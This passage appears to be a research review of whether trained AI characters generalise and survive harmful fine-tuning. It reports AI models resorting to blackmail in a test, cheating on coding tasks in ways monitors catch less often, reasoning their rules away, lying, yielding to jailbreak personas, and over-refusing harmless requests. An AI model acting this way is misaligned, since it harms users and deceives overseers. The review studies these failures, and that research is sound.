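| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI declines them and explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
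| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples with a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the AI, faces temptation in them. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution more closely, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

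The model trained on advice did best in a broad automated audit, whereas training on cases like those in the test improved scores on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same problem. It was trained on test-like cases and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on such cases, so its score is weak evidence of good character.

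Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but with a large enough set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Stories are useful because a narrator can explain why a character acts as it does. However, the models' answers about what Claude believes still differed from their answers about what they themselves believe. This gap remained in Opus 4.5, so a model can evidently know the character well without adopting it.

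The improvements lasted through some further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class and trained each one with reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned were still better aligned afterwards. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

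They also have no systematic evidence on the effect of model size. The controlled experiments used Haiku and Sonnet models, whose parameter counts Anthropic doesn't publish. The larger Opus models improved after similar training, but many other things changed between those releases. Lindsey later said that character training often changes Claude only in narrow contexts, which suggests that results as broad as those from the advice examples are not typical.

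### Good behaviour can spread too

If a few harmful answers can imply a bad character, a few good answers should imply a good one. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, using a version of Mistral 7B they had trained to be helpful but not safe. It gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of this model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had revised the safe answers to fit one of four constitutions. Three represented ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties; and virtue ethics. The fourth described an agent subordinate to humans. Every copy also became much safer on other kinds of request. The smallest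 drop in the rate of harmful responses was about 56 percentage points.

A general habit of refusing could explain these results without any change in ethical outlook. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements, each typical or untypical of a certain ethical view. They use "ethical persona" to mean the set of beliefs and dispositions to expect from someone who holds such a view. A persona is projectable if a model that learns it from a few cases also shows it in very different ones. For example, a model trained on consequentialist answers about harassment should reject following a moral rule when this does more harm than breaking it.

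Each model earned up to 4 points for how highly its own view ranked among its four scores, and up to 4 more for how highly it ranked among the four models on that view. A model whose answers were unrelated to its constitution would average 5 points out of 8.

| Constitution | Trained on many kinds of harm | Trained on one kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
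| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The subordinate models did no better than chance on this measure. The virtue ethics result is also weak evidence, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The consequentialist and deontological results are better evidence that training on one kind of request can convey a specific ethical view, though agreeing with statements is only a form of self-report.

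Del Pinal and colleagues want developers to choose constitutions partly by how well they carry over to new cases, because the safest constitution for familiar cases may not be the safest for new ones. The virtue ethics model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest of those trained only on harassment. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model with no prior safety training, and the researchers did not test whether anything done to the model afterward would undo its new character.

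Training on personality alone can also make a model safer. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models to agree or disagree with 66 statements, such as "I choose words with care", none of which described a harmful request. Llama 3 8B's average error rate on six unfamiliar sets of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Training it to give the opposite answers made it more vulnerable to most attacks, so the traits themselves mattered. But the improved model also refused 97.3% of harmless requests worded to look harmful, so it may have learned caution more than good character. The benefits for Llama 2 7B were small.

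*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) is one of the few studies that compare model sizes. Singh rewarded models for moral reasoning in a game about cooperation, then used prompts to give them personas that undermined their ethics. Under five such attacks, Gemma 2 27B's unethical choices, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of .162 without the training and .031 with it. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a separate ethics test by about 11 percentage points.

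In one attack, the models were told to play a ruthless character from fiction. Moral training roughly halved the attack's effect on the 27-billion-parameter model but did not reduce it on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were inconclusive. This is some evidence that larger models keep a trained character better when prompted to abandon it, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

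A developer could also keep the character training separate from the rest of the model. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used small low-rank corrections to make a model's behaviour fit a constitution. The corrections made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, especially in long contexts, but stronger corrections also made it less willing to answer harmless requests. A correction trained on a base model also worked when attached to the post-trained version. In principle, a developer could reattach a correction after a customer had fine-tuned the model, so the character wouldn't have to survive the fine-tuning by itself.

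### Changing what an example implies

Inoculation prompting reduces the damage that harmful training data does to a model's character. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that calls for the bad behaviour, such as a request for insecure code or a statement that the model is a misaligned AI. The developer leaves this instruction out when people use the model. The method relies on the same idea as Betley's security-course control, that supplying flawed code on request is weak evidence about the Assistant's character.

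In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the instruction lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose a malicious assistant puts a security flaw in 60% of its programs and a good one does so in 2%. The ratio is 30, and two flawed programs bring odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the good assistant almost down to even. If the prompt asks for a flaw, and the malicious assistant complies 95% of the time and the good one 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and it takes about 128 flawed programs to make the odds even.

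But even a ratio of 1.06 would be overwhelming over 6,000 examples, so inoculation must either bring the ratio very close to 1 or benefit from evidence building up more slowly in real training.

Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when they were preceded by an instruction to "stop at nothing". Behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character than behaving well without one.

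Inoculation limits how far the bad behaviour spreads, but the model may still learn to produce it in some contexts. Researchers studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: inoculation prompting, mixing harmless examples into the data, and fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards. The remedies reduced or eliminated misalignment on the usual test questions. But the models misbehaved again when the questions resembled the harmful training data, for example by including cues associated with insecure code.

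They call this conditional misalignment, and it is another if-then profile that ordinary testing would miss. It also casts doubt on how completely GPT-4o recovered after fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code, since that training on good behaviour came after the model had become misaligned.

The timing of the reassurance may also matter. Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that this did not prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to hack. An instruction placed right next to a training example may do more to shape how the model interprets that example than a general statement it read beforehand.

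### Harmful training after character training

The most direct test of whether a trained character holds is to fine-tune the model on data that tends to misalign it. One group of researchers took the 11 characters that Maiya and colleagues had released for Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned each on risky financial, medical and sports advice, and then asked unrelated questions. The share of severely misaligned answers was 7.0% without character training and between 4.4% and 6.0% with it, depending on the character.

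The protection had little to do with whether the character was good. The humorous character did best of the 11, and even the secretly malicious one had a bad-answer rate of 6.0%. That is only 12 fewer bad answers out of 1,200 than the model without character training, so the difference could be chance. The test also seems to miss hidden malice, because the malicious character scored about 98 out of 100 for alignment before the harmful fine-tuning.

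In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the characters again helped, but the sarcastic one had an average alignment score of 66, compared with 85 for the model without character training. This may be because bad advice often reads like sarcasm, so a sarcastic model needs to change less to give it.

The experiment lacked an important control because the comparison model did not get an equal amount of fine-tuning on neutral text. Any earlier fine-tuning might slow down later fine-tuning, regardless of the content of the earlier text. The researchers have since planned a constitution of statements with no moral content, such as "I respond to questions when asked".

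Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained a character more thoroughly and then rewarded the model for violating it. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. Their constitution had five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming a test. They taught the model these rules through documents, then example answers, and finally reinforcement learning in which another model scored how well each answer followed the rules.

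In the first experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. When the researchers kept rewarding models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

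The character therefore delayed the change but did not prevent it. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so the delay did not come from learning that rule. This fits the suspicion that many kinds of earlier training create some resistance to later training.

The trained character did affect how the models broke their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. The character-trained models had evidently not forgotten the rules. Developers could watch for reasoning that explains rules away as a sign that training is rewarding the wrong thing.

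The second experiment rewarded cheating in coding tasks, with similar results. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Mixing in conversations that rewarded following the constitution, including its rule against gaming tests, made no difference to their behavior on coding tasks. Even before this training, the character-trained models had cheated about as often as the original on another set of coding tasks, so the rule had not carried over to that kind of work. Monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating on that set, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot.

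The trained character held up better in behaviour that the researchers had not rewarded. After learning to cheat in code, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied hardly any more often than before, while the original model lied more. But they also took harmful actions more often in a test like the blackmail scenario.

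Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave reasons for the rules with one that did not, and found little difference. This seems to contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, but Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behaviour carried over to new situations, whereas Khursheed and colleagues tested whether it withstood rewards for bad behaviour. The reasons in their constitutions were also unusual, with one justifying honesty and avoiding harm by their benefits to American interests.

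Extreme emergent misalignment stayed near zero in all of these models, including the original, so the experiments can't show whether a trained character would prevent it. An earlier study by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) did find that character training reduced the emergent misalignment caused by teaching a model never to refuse.

Other studies that Khursheed and colleagues cite disagree about whether the effects of training survive later fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models given an equal amount of other training. The experiment on the 11 characters lacked this control. Baines and colleagues (2026) found that a small fraction of conflicting examples in later fine-tuning erased the effects of training on alignment documents. The results may differ because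 models practise the behaviour in reinforcement learning, while documents only describe it.

A character that carries over to more situations isn't necessarily harder to train away. Before the harmful training, Khursheed and colleagues' models refused harmful requests even when they were expressed mathematically, while the original model sometimes answered those. Once the harmful training began, their models soon learned to comply. The broader character seems to have helped mainly by limiting how far the damage spread.

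How this changes with model size is unknown. The tests on the 11 characters used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Khursheed and colleagues used one with 20 billion. All are far smaller than the models in which insecure code had a consistent effect.

To find out how model size affects whether a trained character survives harmful fine-tuning, researchers would need to train the same character into several sizes of one model family, give matched copies an equal amount of neutral fine-tuning instead, and then fine-tune all of them on the same harmful data. They would also need test questions that resemble the harmful data, because a model that behaves badly only on such questions would otherwise appear to have kept its character.
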